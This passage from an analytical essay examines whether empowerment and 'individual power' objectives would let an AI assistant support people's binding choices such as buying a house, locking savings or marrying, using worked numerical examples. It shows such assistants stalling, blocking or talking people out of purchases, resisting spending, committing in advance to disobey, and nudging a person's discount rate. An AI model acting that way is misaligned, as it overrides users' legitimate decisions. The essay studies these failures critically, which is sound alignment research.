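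If the offer stays open, waiting is a better choice for the assistant than buying or refusing. At a horizon of five years, waiting a year keeps the seven other futures and still leaves time to reach the 16 that the house would open up. That makes at least 23 futures, or 4.52 bits, against 4 bits for buying now. A year later, the horizon has also moved on by a year, so the figures are the same and the assistant postpones the purchase again. The assistant counts the house among the person's options every year, but the person never gets it.

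The person who kept putting off the household accounts did so because they gave too little weight to the relief they would feel on Sunday. This assistant procrastinates for the opposite reason. It looks so far ahead that a year's delay makes no difference.

Measuring options at a fixed date would end the postponement, but not at a sensible time. An assistant that measured the person's options on their 80th birthday would have them buy the house at 76, the last year in which the purchase could still increase their options by then. Adding up the options over all the years would give the assistant some reason to act sooner, but how much depends on how it weights near years against distant ones.

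The robot that Heitzig and Potham describe, which asks for confirmation before an irreversible step, also delays more as it looks further ahead, but only slightly. When the person makes a mistake in 10% of steps and the discount factor γ is close to 1, the number of times the person must state the order, including confirmations, is roughly

ln(1 − γ) / ln(0.1)

The number of confirmations rises from one at a γ of 0.99 to three at 0.9999 and five at 0.999999. The delay stays short because the robot's measure gives credit for reaching a goal, and gives less the later the goal is reached. An assistant that counts the options available at a distant date gives no credit for using one of them.

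### Which commitments does a long horizon rescue?

With a long horizon, the assistant will support a commitment that eventually opens more options than it closes, if the person can't put it off. An operation that will save someone's sight, but only if they have it this month, meets both conditions. So do a place on a medical course that the person must accept by Friday and a marriage that allows joint plans with a partner who won't wait.

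A course that accepts new students every year meets only the condition about returns, so the assistant would support enrolling in principle but suggest waiting until next year. An expensive meal eaten alone returns no options, so the assistant resists it however far ahead it looks. It also resists the saver's request for a lock until December, because under the older measure the lock only removes futures, at any horizon.

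Having a child is a less clear case. The parents get their choice of holidays back after about 20 years, and they can't postpone the decision indefinitely. An assistant with a horizon of 25 years might therefore stop resisting. But it would do so because of the options that a grown-up son or daughter brings, and it would have reason to resist again if it predicted that the child would need lifelong care. Few parents would want an assistant to judge the decision that way.

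### Zhao's dilemma

Zhao argued to Cannell that a cut-off that is too short makes the assistant short-sighted, while one that is too long makes it always have people save more and never let them spend their money. A fixed cut-off also treats outcomes just before and just after it very differently. With a four-year horizon, for example, the assistant would give full weight to a qualification that opens up options after three years and eleven months, and no weight to one that takes two months longer. Zhao suggested that the cut-off might have to vary, but doubted that this would be easy to build.

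In the house example, few horizons avoid both failures. When the offer stays open and the person can decide once a year, only a four-year horizon leads the assistant to support buying now. With a three-year horizon it ignores the benefits, and with a five-year horizon it postpones the purchase. If the person could decide on any day, the range of horizons that work would be only one day wide. A horizon in that range would still suit only this house, since another purchase might bring benefits after six months and a degree after six years. To set the horizon separately for each decision, the assistant would need to know when each commitment starts to bring benefits and whether the person wants it now, but it was supposed to work without knowing what the person wants.

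Cannell accepts part of this, saying in the discussion of *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that empowerment is a good proxy only for the long-term part of what people want, beyond some reasonable cut-off. Cannell adds that death limits the horizon, because a person's empowerment collapses when they die. But a limit of several decades is still far beyond the point at which the assistant starts to postpone. Cannell also expects future people to live much longer, which would remove even that limit.

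Cannell's main defence is still that plans converge over long horizons, which Cannell says experiments show happening quickly compared with a human lifetime. The agents in the experiments Cannell lists mostly acquire means of pursuing goals, for example by picking up keys, escaping from predators or learning to walk.

Convergence of that kind applies to the early part of a plan. Suppose one person wants a house and another wants a boat, and each needs ten years of savings. Their best plans are identical for ten years, and an assistant that maximised empowerment would help them both. In the eleventh year, one buys a house and the other buys a boat, but the assistant's plan is to keep saving. If they wanted things that took 30 years to afford, the three plans would match for longer but would still differ when the time came to buy.

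### What the theorem proves

Cannell also states the argument as a limit. As the discount factor approaches 1, planning to maximise a person's power should lead to approximately the same plans as maximising what the person really values, for a wide class of values. The strongest formal result in this direction is Theorem 3.1 of *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which links effective empowerment to reward. It is more modest than Cannell's claim, because it limits how little reward a person can get and does not show that the best plans are the same. The inequality is

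√E ≤ (β / e) · J

Here E is effective empowerment, and J is the reward the person obtains, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all the rewards they might be pursuing. The number e is about 2.718. The factor β, which is unrelated to the β of present bias, measures how reliably the person chooses better actions over worse ones. The inequality holds for any positive β once the discount factor is close enough to 1, but the theorem doesn't give a figure for how close.

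Suppose β is about 5.4, so that J must be at least half of √E. An effective empowerment of 0.16 then guarantees an average reward of at least 0.2, and an effective empowerment of 0.64 guarantees at least 0.4. (The proof uses natural logarithms, so these figures are not in bits.) Because the guarantee is only a minimum, an assistant can increase a person's empowerment and leave them worse off without contradicting the theorem. For example, it could raise their effective empowerment from 0.16 to 0.64 while reducing their average reward from 0.6 to 0.45, and the inequality would hold before and after.

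One of the proof's two assumptions, skill coverage, is that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. This is like cutting a stick at random into as many pieces as there are states, with every way of cutting it equally likely, and using the length of each piece as the reward for one state. Under this assumption, living in the house one has chosen is on average worth no more than standing in a car park. According to the paper, the argument can work for other distributions of reward with a correction term that favours the more likely states. But a designer could add the right correction only by knowing what people are likely to want.

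The other assumption is ergodicity. In the paper's wording, the human and the robot must have some way of behaving that gives every state a positive probability of occurring in the future, given their starting state. Taken literally, this permits binding choices. For someone who hasn't decided yet, ending up in the house and ending up at university are both possible, even if neither state leads to the other.

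The proof needs a stronger assumption. Its first step is that when the discount factor is close to 1, the probabilities of future states no longer depend on the person's current state or next action. This is true only if people cannot permanently shut themselves off from states they could otherwise have reached.

Suppose a person lives in one of two cities and has a 20% chance each year of moving to the other. After ten years, the chance that they are in the northern city is 50.3% if they started there and 49.7% if they started in the southern one, so the starting point hardly matters. If moving south is permanent, anyone who starts in the south can never be in the north, so the starting point always matters and the first step of the proof fails.

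Once an action's direct effects have faded, it is informative about the distant future only because it reveals what the person is trying to achieve, and therefore where they will tend to spend their time. People's actions reveal much about their aims only if some actions serve those aims noticeably better than others, in which case people get a noticeable reward for choosing the better ones. The theorem is therefore about a person who can keep steering towards what they want. A binding choice, however, affects the distant future directly, and continues to do so even if the person's aims change.

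The ergodicity assumption suits many of the environments in which researchers test assistants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* points out that an environment that regularly restarts, and can restart in any state, automatically satisfies the assumption. In a game of this kind, a mistake that a player can't undo lasts only until the next restart.

Few choices are arguably strictly irreversible, since people get divorced and sell houses. The theorem might therefore apply, but only if the assistant looked ahead for much longer than it takes to undo a choice, so that the effects of the choice had time to fade. If owners keep a house for 20 years on average, a horizon ten times as long would be 200 years, which is longer than anyone lives. Death is also a state that no one leaves, so it breaks the theorem's assumption of reversibility even for a person who could undo every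 other choice.

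## Does discounting the future resolve the conflict?

Steiner and Byrnes objected that an empowering AI would have them save money and never spend it. In reply, Cannell suggested in the discussion of *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* tuning the AI's discount rate to match the person's own. The AI would then accept some loss of the person's later wealth and options to give them more now.

A discount rate is the extra reward a person needs to wait a year. Someone who values $100 now and $133 in a year equally has a rate of 33%. The matching discount factor, d, is 1/(1 + rate), or about 0.75.

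Cannell warns that too much discounting causes "divergence". The case for empowerment depends on people with different goals following similar plans for a long time, as the future house buyer and the future boat buyer do while they save. At a discount rate of 33% a year, a purchase ten years away has only about 6% of its full weight, so neither buyer has much reason to save for it. They are more likely to buy different things this year, and an assistant that doesn't know their goals can't tell which. Matching an impatient person's discount rate therefore weakens the main reason for using empowerment.

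### The house purchase with a discount factor

Suppose the assistant scores each year by the futures the person can choose among in that year, and multiplies the score by d for each year of delay. The person has eight futures this year and will buy the house at the end of it, which leaves two futures in every later year. If the assistant allows the purchase, the total is

3 + d + d² + d³ + … = 3 + d/(1 − d)

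If it blocks the purchase now and for good, seven futures remain every year, and the total is 2.81/(1 − d).

| Discount rate per year | d | Allow the purchase | Block it for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900% | 0.05 | 3.05 | 2.96 |
| 900% | 0.10 | 3.11 | 3.12 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 4.25 | 6.32 |
| 33% | 0.75 | 6.03 | 11.31 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 23.00 | 58.95 |

Multiplying both totals by 1 − d reduces the comparison to 3 − 2d against 2.81, so blocking scores higher whenever d is above about 0.10. For the assistant to give way, the person would need a discount rate of about 940% a year, which means they would rather have $100 today than $1,000 next year.

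The threshold is even harder to meet if the purchase is sooner. If the person will sign the contract in a month, d is the weight of an outcome a month away, which is about 0.98 at a yearly rate of 33%. The assistant would give way only if a month's delay removed nine tenths of an outcome's weight.

Even an assistant with a d of 0.05 doesn't favour the purchase. It leaves the option open because blocking it would immediately reduce the person's empowerment by 0.19 bits, and it gives almost no weight to the 2 bits they will lose next year. If it can delay the purchase by a year without closing off the option, it avoids that later loss and gains 2d bits. The assistant therefore has a reason to stall or to talk the person out of buying whenever d is above zero.

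Discounting changes how much weight the person's options have at each date. It can shrink the loss that follows buying a house, but it can't turn the loss into a gain, because the formula assigns no value at any date to living in the house. An assistant that discounted the future enough to stop opposing the purchase would also be poor at any help that takes several steps.

### A commitment that pays off later

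Adding up yearly scores improves on a fixed horizon in one way. In the version of the house example where the loan leaves the owner two futures for three years and 16 after that, buying at once scores 1 bit a year for three years and 4 bits a year from then on. With a discount factor of d, the total is (1 + 3d³)/(1 − d). When d is above about 0.84 (a discount rate below about 18%), this is higher than the total for turning down an offer that is about to expire.

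If the offer stays open, the person has 3 bits in each year of waiting. The assistant then prefers buying now to waiting when the discount rate is below about 14%, because each year of waiting delays the years in which the person has 4 bits. So a patient assistant of this kind doesn't postpone the purchase for ever, unlike the one with a five-year horizon.

Matching the person's own discount rate can undo this improvement. If that rate is 33%, the assistant gives too little weight to the later years and resists a purchase that a more patient assistant would support. No single rate makes the assistant support both house purchases. It supports buying the house that restores the buyer's options only at rates below 18%, and the house that never restores them only at rates above 940%. At every rate in between, it resists both purchases.

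### Saving in order to spend

People usually save so that they can spend later. Modigliani's Nobel lecture, *Life Cycle, Individual Thrift and the Wealth of Nations* (1985), reviewed the best-known economic theory of this behaviour, the life-cycle hypothesis. In its simplest form, people build up wealth while they work and use it up in retirement.

Suppose someone earns $30,000 a year for 40 years and then lives for another 20 without working. Ignoring interest, they can spend $20,000 in each of the 60 years. Their savings rise to $400,000 by the time they retire and, if the plan succeeds, fall to zero when they die.

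An empowering assistant would help with the first 40 years of this plan and resist much of the rest. If the number of things a person can buy is proportional to their savings, each halving of the balance reduces their empowerment by 1 bit. Spending $20,000 in the first year of retirement removes only 0.07 bits, but spending the same amount when $40,000 is left removes a full bit. The assistant's resistance therefore grows as the plan nears completion. It would still have reason to pay for food and medicine, because a dead person has no options, but it would have no such reason to pay for a holiday.

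A higher discount rate can make the assistant prefer to withdraw savings early. Suppose a deposit will be large enough next year to buy any one of 64 things, but the saver can withdraw it now and have enough for any one of 16. Withdrawing now gives 4 bits of empowerment a year, starting this year, while waiting gives none this year and 6 bits a year afterwards. The assistant prefers to withdraw if the annual discount rate is above 50%.

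That is the exchange Cannell describes, in which the person gives up later options for earlier ones. But once the money is in an ordinary account, the assistant has a reason to leave it there. Keeping it provides 4 bits every year, and the score leaves out the meal or holiday it could buy. The assistant therefore scores an unspent balance above a spent one, however heavily it discounts the future.

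### What is a person's own discount rate?

The proposal also assumes that each person has a discount rate for the assistant to copy. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting*, collected estimates from 42 studies, with yearly rates from −6% to infinity. A negative rate means that people preferred to wait, and an infinite one means that no later reward would have made up for the delay. Newer studies didn't agree with each other any better than older ones did. In one 1981 study alone, the rates ranged from 7% to 345%.

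Part of the trouble is that researchers infer the discount rate from choices that can depend on more than impatience. Someone who takes $100 now over $200 in ten years may be impatient, or may expect to invest the $100 at more than 7.2% a year and end up with more than $200. Frederick and colleagues point out that if people could borrow and lend freely at the market rate, researchers could not infer anything about their patience from their choices between sums of money.

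The way a choice is presented matters too. In an experiment they describe, most people preferred a dinner at a fine French restaurant in one month to the same dinner in two months. A second group chose the order of two dinners, one at the restaurant and one at home, and most wanted to eat at home in the first month and at the restaurant in the second. The first answer suggests a positive discount rate and the second a negative one, although people in the first group would probably have eaten at home in the other month.

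More recent work has narrowed the estimate of the average discount rate but has not produced a single rate. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual Discount Rates*, combined the results of published experiments and found a mean rate of 80% a year. They estimate that the true mean is 33%, because researchers tend to omit zero or negative estimates, which look like mistakes, but keep very high ones. They also found that people are less patient about health than about money, and that laboratory experiments give higher rates than field experiments.

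These differences would change what the assistant did in the example above. It would break into the deposit at a rate of 80% but leave it alone at 33%. A designer could measure the user's own rate instead of relying on an average, but would still have to decide whether to ask about money or health, and whether to present the choices individually or in sequence.

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell argues that people discount the future because they are uncertain about it, so those who can foresee and control more of it will become more patient. Cannell also accepts that an AI working for someone's long-term empowerment may have an incentive to change that person's discount rate to match its own, but considers this a minor change compared with replacing their goals.

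Uncertainty explains some impatience, since a promised reward may never arrive. But a person who wants to see their grandchildren while the children are young isn't making a forecasting error. If the assistant made that person more patient, it would remove the disagreement by changing the person, which is what Steiner feared. If it kept matching the person's discount rate, it would also become more patient, and would give more weight to the options that the person loses by spending.

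### Copying a present-biased rate

No single yearly discount rate describes the choices of people with present bias. Cheung, Tymula and Wang's *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2025) combined 86 studies of β, the factor by which such people multiply the weight of everything that isn't immediate. The average was 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards. An assistant that copied a person's β would therefore need one value for money and another for what money can buy.

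The saver from the earlier example spends everything this week unless the bank locks the account. Suppose the assistant predicts this correctly and counts only the choices the saver will actually face. Without a lock, the saver chooses among four small things this week (2 bits) and has nothing left in December. With a lock, the saver has no choice this week but can choose among eight larger things in December (3 bits). Without ordinary discounting, the lock scores 3β and no lock scores 2, so the assistant supports the lock only when β is above two thirds.

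| The saver's β | Score without a lock | Score with a lock | The assistant's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 2 | 2.81 | Lock the account |
| 0.75 | 2 | 2.25 | Lock the account |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.50 | Leave it open |

The assistant would support a lock for savers with a mild bias but oppose it for those with a strong bias, who have the most to gain from it. By leaving the account open, it would in effect help the strongly biased saver spend the money. It would most prefer the money to stay unlocked and unspent, which scores 3.5 bits when β is 0.5, but it has already predicted that this won't happen.

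The assistant's preference also depends on when the saver asks. A week before payday, both the small purchases and the December ones lie in the future, so β reduces them equally. For the saver with a β of 0.5, the lock then scores 1.5 bits, compared with 1 bit without it, and the assistant agrees to set it up. On payday, the same assistant has a reason to undo the lock if it can, because an assistant that copies a person's present bias also copies their tendency to abandon plans.

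A designer could avoid this by copying only the discount rate that people apply to choices in the distant future. People's behaviour offers some support for this approach. Frederick and colleagues note that people sometimes pour vodka down the drain so that they won't drink it the next day, but rarely take steps to ensure they will have alcohol when they crave it. This suggests that people identify more with their long-term plans than with their cravings.

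But a designer who chose the long-term rate would be deciding which of a person's conflicting preferences should count, rather than simply copying the person's own rate. Even with that rate, the assistant would support the saver's lock until December but then have a reason to keep the money unspent when the saver wanted to make the planned purchase.

### Separating two kinds of patience

Cannell's proposal uses one discount rate for everything. Heitzig and Potham use two discount factors, because waiting to reach a goal is different from having power later.

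The first discount factor, γₕ, applies to the time a person takes to reach a goal, on the grounds that goals can become irrelevant while people wait. If someone would be certain to qualify as a doctor in six years if they tried, their capability to attain that goal is γₕ⁶, which is 0.74 when γₕ is 0.95 a year and 0.18 when it is 0.75. With the lower value, the robot assigns little loss to the person taking a binding job that rules out medicine, and little benefit to helping them start the training.

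If every goal is equally distant, a low γₕ doesn't reduce the power a person loses when a commitment closes off some of those goals. Individual power, the measure that Heitzig and Potham build from these capabilities, is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of their squares, with the exponent they favour. Suppose γₕ is 0.5, every goal is a year away, and a commitment cuts the number of attainable goals from eight to two. Power then falls from log₂(8 × 0.25), or 1 bit, to log₂(2 × 0.25), or −1 bit. The loss is 2 bits, the same as without discounting. Heitzig and Potham require this property so that an equal delay to every goal never changes how the robot ranks two situations.

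The second factor, γᵣ, sets how much weight the robot gives to the person's future power relative to their present power. When γᵣ is close to 0, the robot disregards how a commitment will affect the person's power in later years. When it is close to 1, the robot gives heavy weight to a permanent loss of power, but also to options that the commitment will restore after a few years.

Their reassuring result that the robot eventually carries out an irreversible order comes from an example in which they set γᵣ to 0. The robot therefore gives no weight to the power the person loses once it obeys. The result doesn't show that a patient robot would be equally willing to obey.

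Heitzig and Potham also describe a version in which the robot uses a separate discount factor for each person, which could reflect that person's life expectancy. This is easier to justify than copying people's impatience, but it would rarely resolve the conflict in the house example. If the chance of surviving another year were the only reason for discounting, the assistant would still block the purchase unless the buyer had less than about a 10% chance of living that long.

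Having two discount factors lets a designer respect a person's impatience without making the robot equally impatient. With a low γₕ and a high γᵣ, the robot would prioritise goals the person can reach soon and still take account of what happens to them in 20 years. However, a high γᵣ also gives the most weight to any lasting loss of power, whether it comes from a gambling debt or from buying a house the person has always wanted.

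## Does counting attainable goals instead of reachable states resolve the conflict?

A designer could also have the assistant count the goals a person could attain instead of the states they could reach, as Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They revised the measure in August 2026. It removes some of the conflicts described so far, including the one over locked savings, but not the one over the house.

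### How the measure works

A goal is a set of states. "Own a house", for example, is the set of states in which the person owns one. The assistant has a list of goals the person might have, but no belief about which one they do have. Every possible state must satisfy at least one goal on the list.

For each goal, the assistant calculates the person's goal-attainment capability, which is the discounted probability that they would reach the goal if they pursued it:

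C(s, g) = 1 if goal g already holds in state s

C(s, g) = γₕ · expected value of C(s′, g) otherwise

Here s′ is the next state and γₕ is the discount factor for waiting. The capability is 0 if the model ends before the person reaches the goal. For example, if γₕ is 0.95, someone with an 80% chance of buying a house next year, and no chance after that, has a capability of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The probability comes from a model of how the person behaves when pursuing that goal, including their mistakes, and of how the assistant and other people behave.

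Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

individual power = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

Heitzig and Potham require the exponent ζ to be greater than 1, which rewards reliability, and they favour 2. With an exponent of 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1² + 1²), or 1 bit. Someone who can choose among four outcomes, but has only a 50% chance of getting the one they choose, has log₂(4 × 0.5²), or 0 bits. With an exponent of 1, both would have 1 bit.

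The last step adds up power over time. Let X be the sum inside the logarithm, so that X is 8 for a person with eight certain options. For one person, with the remaining settings at 1, the assistant's score is

long-term power = −log₂ of the expected value of (1/X₀ + γᵣ/X₁ + γᵣ²/X₂ + …)

where X₀ is this year's sum, X₁ is next year's, and γᵣ is the weight the assistant gives to later power. Because each term is 1/X, a year with few options lowers the score a great deal, and years with many options can't easily make up for it. The assistant chooses higher-scoring actions more often, but not always, in case the measure or the model is wrong.

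### Conflicts that disappear

An empowering assistant had a reason to refuse the saver's lock, which ruled out four small purchases this week and left eight larger ones in December. Individual power can reverse this because it accounts for the saver's weakness of will. Suppose the saver's attempts to keep the money until December succeed one time in four. Ignoring discounting, X is 4 + 8 × 0.25², or 4.5, without the lock and 8 with it. Power rises from 2.17 bits to 3, so the assistant supports the lock, as it would for any saver who succeeds less than about 71% of the time. The result is the same if the saver wants the money only for school fees, whereas effective empowerment gave the lock no credit in that case.

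But the result still depends on how many goals of each kind are on the list. If the saver could buy any of 12 small things this week, X would be at least 12 without the lock and 8 with it. The assistant would then refuse the lock even for a saver who failed every time.

Individual power also takes into account what other people do. In the example of the married couple, the user's empowerment didn't rise if the partner alone decided whether they would start a business together. The user's capability does rise in that case, because capability is the probability that the business will exist if the user wants it, whoever decides.

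More options don't always increase a person's power. Suppose a person faced with k options picks the one they want with probability 20/(19 + k). They have 2.13 bits of power with eight options, 2.40 with 19, and only 2.07 with 50, because they choose wrongly more often. Heitzig and Potham show that their robot would offer this person about 19 options, while a robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible.

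### The house purchase looks the same

If a person can attain k goals with certainty, their individual power is log₂ k, the same as the empowerment of a person who can reach k states. The house buyer therefore still scores 2.81 bits if the assistant blocks the purchase and 1 bit after buying.

The measure penalises an assistant for refusing, because it measures what the person can achieve given the assistant's own behaviour. The person who could marry any of three people or stay single has four attainable goals, which gives 2 bits of power. An assistant that would always prevent a wedding leaves only one of those goals attainable, so power falls to 0 before anyone has proposed. An assistant that would prevent only one of the three weddings lowers it to 1.58 bits. Empowerment also falls in these cases if the designer calculates it under the assistant's actual behaviour. With either measure,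 the assistant must weigh this loss against the options that the marriage would remove.

### Asking again before obeying

In Proposition 8, Heitzig and Potham's main result about irreversible choices, a person wants a robot to do either A or B. The robot first commits to a number k, then acts once the person has given the same order k times in a row. If they contradict themselves, it restarts the count. The person makes a mistake in 10% of steps, and γₕ is 0.99.

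| Times the person must state the order | Capability for either goal | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.67 bits |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.89 bits |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.88 bits |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.82 bits |

If the robot obeys at once, it does the wrong thing one time in ten, but if it asks for confirmation once, it does so only when the person makes the same mistake twice in a row. A second confirmation would prevent few more errors and take longer, so the robot asks once and then obeys. The 2025 version gave three statements instead of two because its calculation left out the time the first round takes.

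In this game, a robot that maximised empowerment over a horizon of two steps would also ask for confirmation, contrary to Heitzig and Potham's claim that it would have no reason to. The measure ignores mistakes, but asking increases the number of states the person can reach. If the robot obeys at once, the person can bring about two states, A or B, which is 1 bit. If it asks once, the person can bring about A, B or a return to the start, where they are still undecided. That makes three states, which is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

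They also claim that a robot maximising effective empowerment, the measure from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, would obey right away. With the same error rate, a discount factor of 0.99 and a person equally likely to want A or B, effective empowerment is 1 bit if the robot obeys at once and about 1.01 bits if it asks once, so the robot would be almost indifferent. The measure can give the robot a clear reason to stall in the house example, where a purchase removes choices the person would otherwise go on making.

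### What happens when later power counts

Besides setting γᵣ to 0, Proposition 8 assumes only two goals, A and B. A robot that never obeyed would make both unattainable, so refusing carries a very large penalty. Neither assumption fits the house purchase, where refusing removes one of eight goals and the purchase affects every later year.

Suppose an assistant must decide now whether it will carry out the purchase if the person ever orders it. Each year adds 1/8 to the sum in the formula while all eight goals are attainable, 1/7 if the assistant has ruled out the house, and 1/2 once the person has bought it. Ruling out the house therefore adds 1/56 in each year when the person would not yet have bought it, and saves 5/14 in each year after they would have. The saving is 20 times the increase, so a small chance of a purchase is enough to make the assistant rule out the house.

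| Weight on later power (γᵣ) | Highest yearly chance of buying at which the assistant allows it |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 0.26% |
| 0.99 | 0.05% |

The assistant in the 2025 version predicts what people will do by drawing a goal at random from the list at each step. With eight goals, the yearly chance of buying would be 12.5%, and the assistant would allow the purchase only if γᵣ was below about 0.29. Heitzig and Potham set γᵣ at 0.99 in their simulation.

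They work through a more extreme case, in which a robot can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. If the person's X is 100 when awake and 1 in a coma, and γᵣ is 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the chance of their taking it at each step is below about one in a million. Most people would welcome that caution. But in the formula, a coma differs from a marriage only in how many goals remain attainable afterwards.

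The 2025 version also says that a robot that gives some weight to later power would ask for more confirmations, because delay preserves the person's power. This is true if the model continues after the robot obeys. If the model stops there, the assistant has a reason to hurry, because each further year adds to a sum that lowers the score. A model that stopped at the person's death would have a worse version of this fault. With a γᵣ of 0.95, dying now would add 1 to the sum, while living indefinitely with eight attainable goals would add 2.5, so death would score better. Designers therefore have to keep counting after the robot obeys or the person dies, as the coma example does.

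### The assistant's commitments and the person's

The robot in Proposition 8 also obeys because it has committed to doing so before the order arrives. Without that commitment, it would compare only the states that follow its next action. The person would have 1 bit of power next year if it carried out the house purchase and 2.81 bits if it refused, so it would refuse even if γᵣ were 0. Being willing to obey raises the person's power before they give the order, but that benefit has passed by the time they give it. Strotz described this problem, in which an agent will abandon its plan unless it can bind itself.

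Heitzig and Potham state in Proposition 9 that a robot has reason to bind itself when it can. People can plan better when they know how it will react. The 2025 version gives an example in which the robot does A or B depending on which of two buttons a person presses. If the buttons aren't labelled, the person has to guess, so each goal has a capability of 0.5 and power is log₂(2 × 0.5²), or −1 bit. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to the labels, a person who makes no mistakes has 1 bit of power.

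The proof covers one perfectly rational person and a robot that can commit to any complete plan of behaviour. It shows that the robot does at least as well by committing to the highest-scoring plan as by leaving the person to guess, but that plan may involve disobeying the person. At a γᵣ of 0.95, it usually includes blocking the house purchase, so the robot would commit to blocking it and tell the buyer. The proof also assumes that the robot would follow the highest-scoring plan even without committing to it, which isn't always true. When γᵣ is 0, that plan is to carry out the purchase, but a robot that chose one step at a time would refuse the order.

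The proposition is about the assistant's promises, which add to the goals a person can attain. A person's own binding choice usually removes attainable goals, and the proposition gives the assistant no reason to help with it. An assistant that maximises this measure would support a person's commitment only when it makes enough other goals easier to attain, as with the saver's lock or a marriage that makes joint plans possible.

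The one experiment in the 2025 version doesn't test any of this, because the simulated person gave up nothing by walking through the door that a simulated robot unlocked. The robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way, so that the person could reach more squares in a small grid. It did so in all five training runs, without information about which square the person wanted.

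### How empowerment and individual power are related

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that the two measures are connected through a quantity they call goal revelation. This is the number of bits that somebody watching events would learn about which goal the person was pursuing. For one person with a fixed goal and a limited number of steps, they showed that

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence of the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment

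The first inequality holds because, if people usually attain what they pursue, an observer can usually guess a person's goal from what they attain. The second holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The third holds because empowerment is a maximum over ways of acting, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them.

With N equally likely goals that exclude one another, the floor is

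floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e · log₂(N − 1), where e = 1 − 2^(individual power) / N

Here h(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no event with probability e, and the floor is 0 if individual power is too low. Suppose there are two goals and the person attains whichever one they pursue 90% of the time. With an exponent of 1, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow, e is 0.1 and the floor is 0.53 bits. If the other 10% of attempts fail in the same way for both goals, goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

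The chain doesn't work in the other direction, as two counterexamples show. The first quantifies the problem of irrelevant switches. A person has four possible goals, seven switches that affect nothing they want, and three steps in which to act. The assistant can make either the switches or the goals respond to the person.

| | Switches respond | Goals respond |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
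| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Goals the person can attain | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The person can flip one of the seven switches or none at each of three steps, which gives 8³, or 512, possible histories. If the goals respond, the person can attain one of four goals at one of three moments, or none, which gives 13 histories. An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the switches, while one that maximised individual power would choose the goals.

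The second counterexample swaps the controls for the person who attains either of two goals 90% of the time, so that pursuing one goal produces the other. An observer who knows about the swap learns as much as before, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. Similarly, if the assistant blocks only the house, and the house buyer visibly tries and fails to buy it, an observer still knows exactly what the buyer wanted. Goal revelation stays at 3 bits, the maximum for eight goals.

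These examples support Heitzig and Potham's decision to count goals. Only individual power guarantees anything about whether people get what they pursue. But Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, do not claim that any of the three quantities is a safe objective by itself. They mention a companion manuscript on how an assistant that maximises attainable goals could manipulate which goals are on the list. The chain also compares scores at a single moment, whereas the conflict over binding choices arises when scores are added up over the states an assistant's behaviour leads to. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that adding up scores this way can change the ranking.

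They suggest a way to monitor assistants in use, by comparing how often people attain what they pursue with how often they would by chance. Suppose people succeed 80% of the time, and a typical course of events satisfies a quarter of the goals on the list whatever they pursue. Goal revelation must then be at least 0.96 bits. This comparison could reveal an assistant that frustrates people generally, but an average would easily miss one that helped with 99 requests and blocked the hundredth, even if that request was for something as important as a wedding.

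### One blocked goal among many

Individual power gives every goal on the list equal weight, including the many that a person doesn't have, so the loss from blocking one goal shrinks as the list grows. The table compares this loss with the loss from a binding choice that leaves two attainable goals.

| Attainable goals before the choice | Loss if the assistant blocks one | Loss if the person makes the binding choice |
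|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.19 bits | 2 bits |
| 100 | 0.014 bits | 5.6 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 bits | 9.0 bits |

A fuller list of what people might want makes the conflict worse, because refusing then reduces measured empowerment less and the binding choice reduces it more. Heitzig and Potham want the list to be broad so that the assistant doesn't need to know the person's goals, but that breadth gives the one goal the person does have very little weight.

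The assistant is even less likely to obey because it does not always pick the higher-scoring action. The case most favourable to obedience is an assistant that gives no weight to later power. If such an assistant chose between committing to carry out the purchase and committing to block it, with the setting from the 2025 simulation, it would choose to carry it out about 66% of the time with eight goals and 50.1% of the time with 1,000.

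The house could count for more in individual power if the assistant knew the person was much more likely to want it than the other 999 things. Heitzig and Potham mention that a designer could weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it, but the assistant would then have to estimate what the person wants.

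## Does adding goal inference resolve the conflict?

An assistant that knew someone wanted a particular house would have much less reason to stop them from buying it. Several people have therefore proposed combining empowerment with goal inference, so that the assistant keeps a person's options open until it knows what they want, then helps them get it. The proposals differ on whether being sure of a person's goal always outweighs the options they would lose.

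### Where inference fails and empowerment succeeds

The best experimental argument for combining empowerment with goal inference is a grid experiment by Du and colleagues, in which the assistant could move heavy blocks that trapped a simulated person. They ran 100 trials with the person in the centre of the grid, surrounded by four blocks, and 100 with the person trapped in a corner by two. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

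| Assistant | Person in the centre | Person in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one correct | 100% (2.57) | 100% (4.35) |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% (2.27) | 90% (4.35) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, neither correct | 55% (3.3) | 92% (4.51) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (4.8) | 100% (5.24) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (1.91) | 100% (4.1) |

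Inference worked better than empowerment when the list of candidate goals was short and included the real one. The average of 2.27 steps in the second row is low only because it leaves out the failures. Trials stopped after 1,000 steps, and counting each failure as 1,000 steps would raise the average to about 501.

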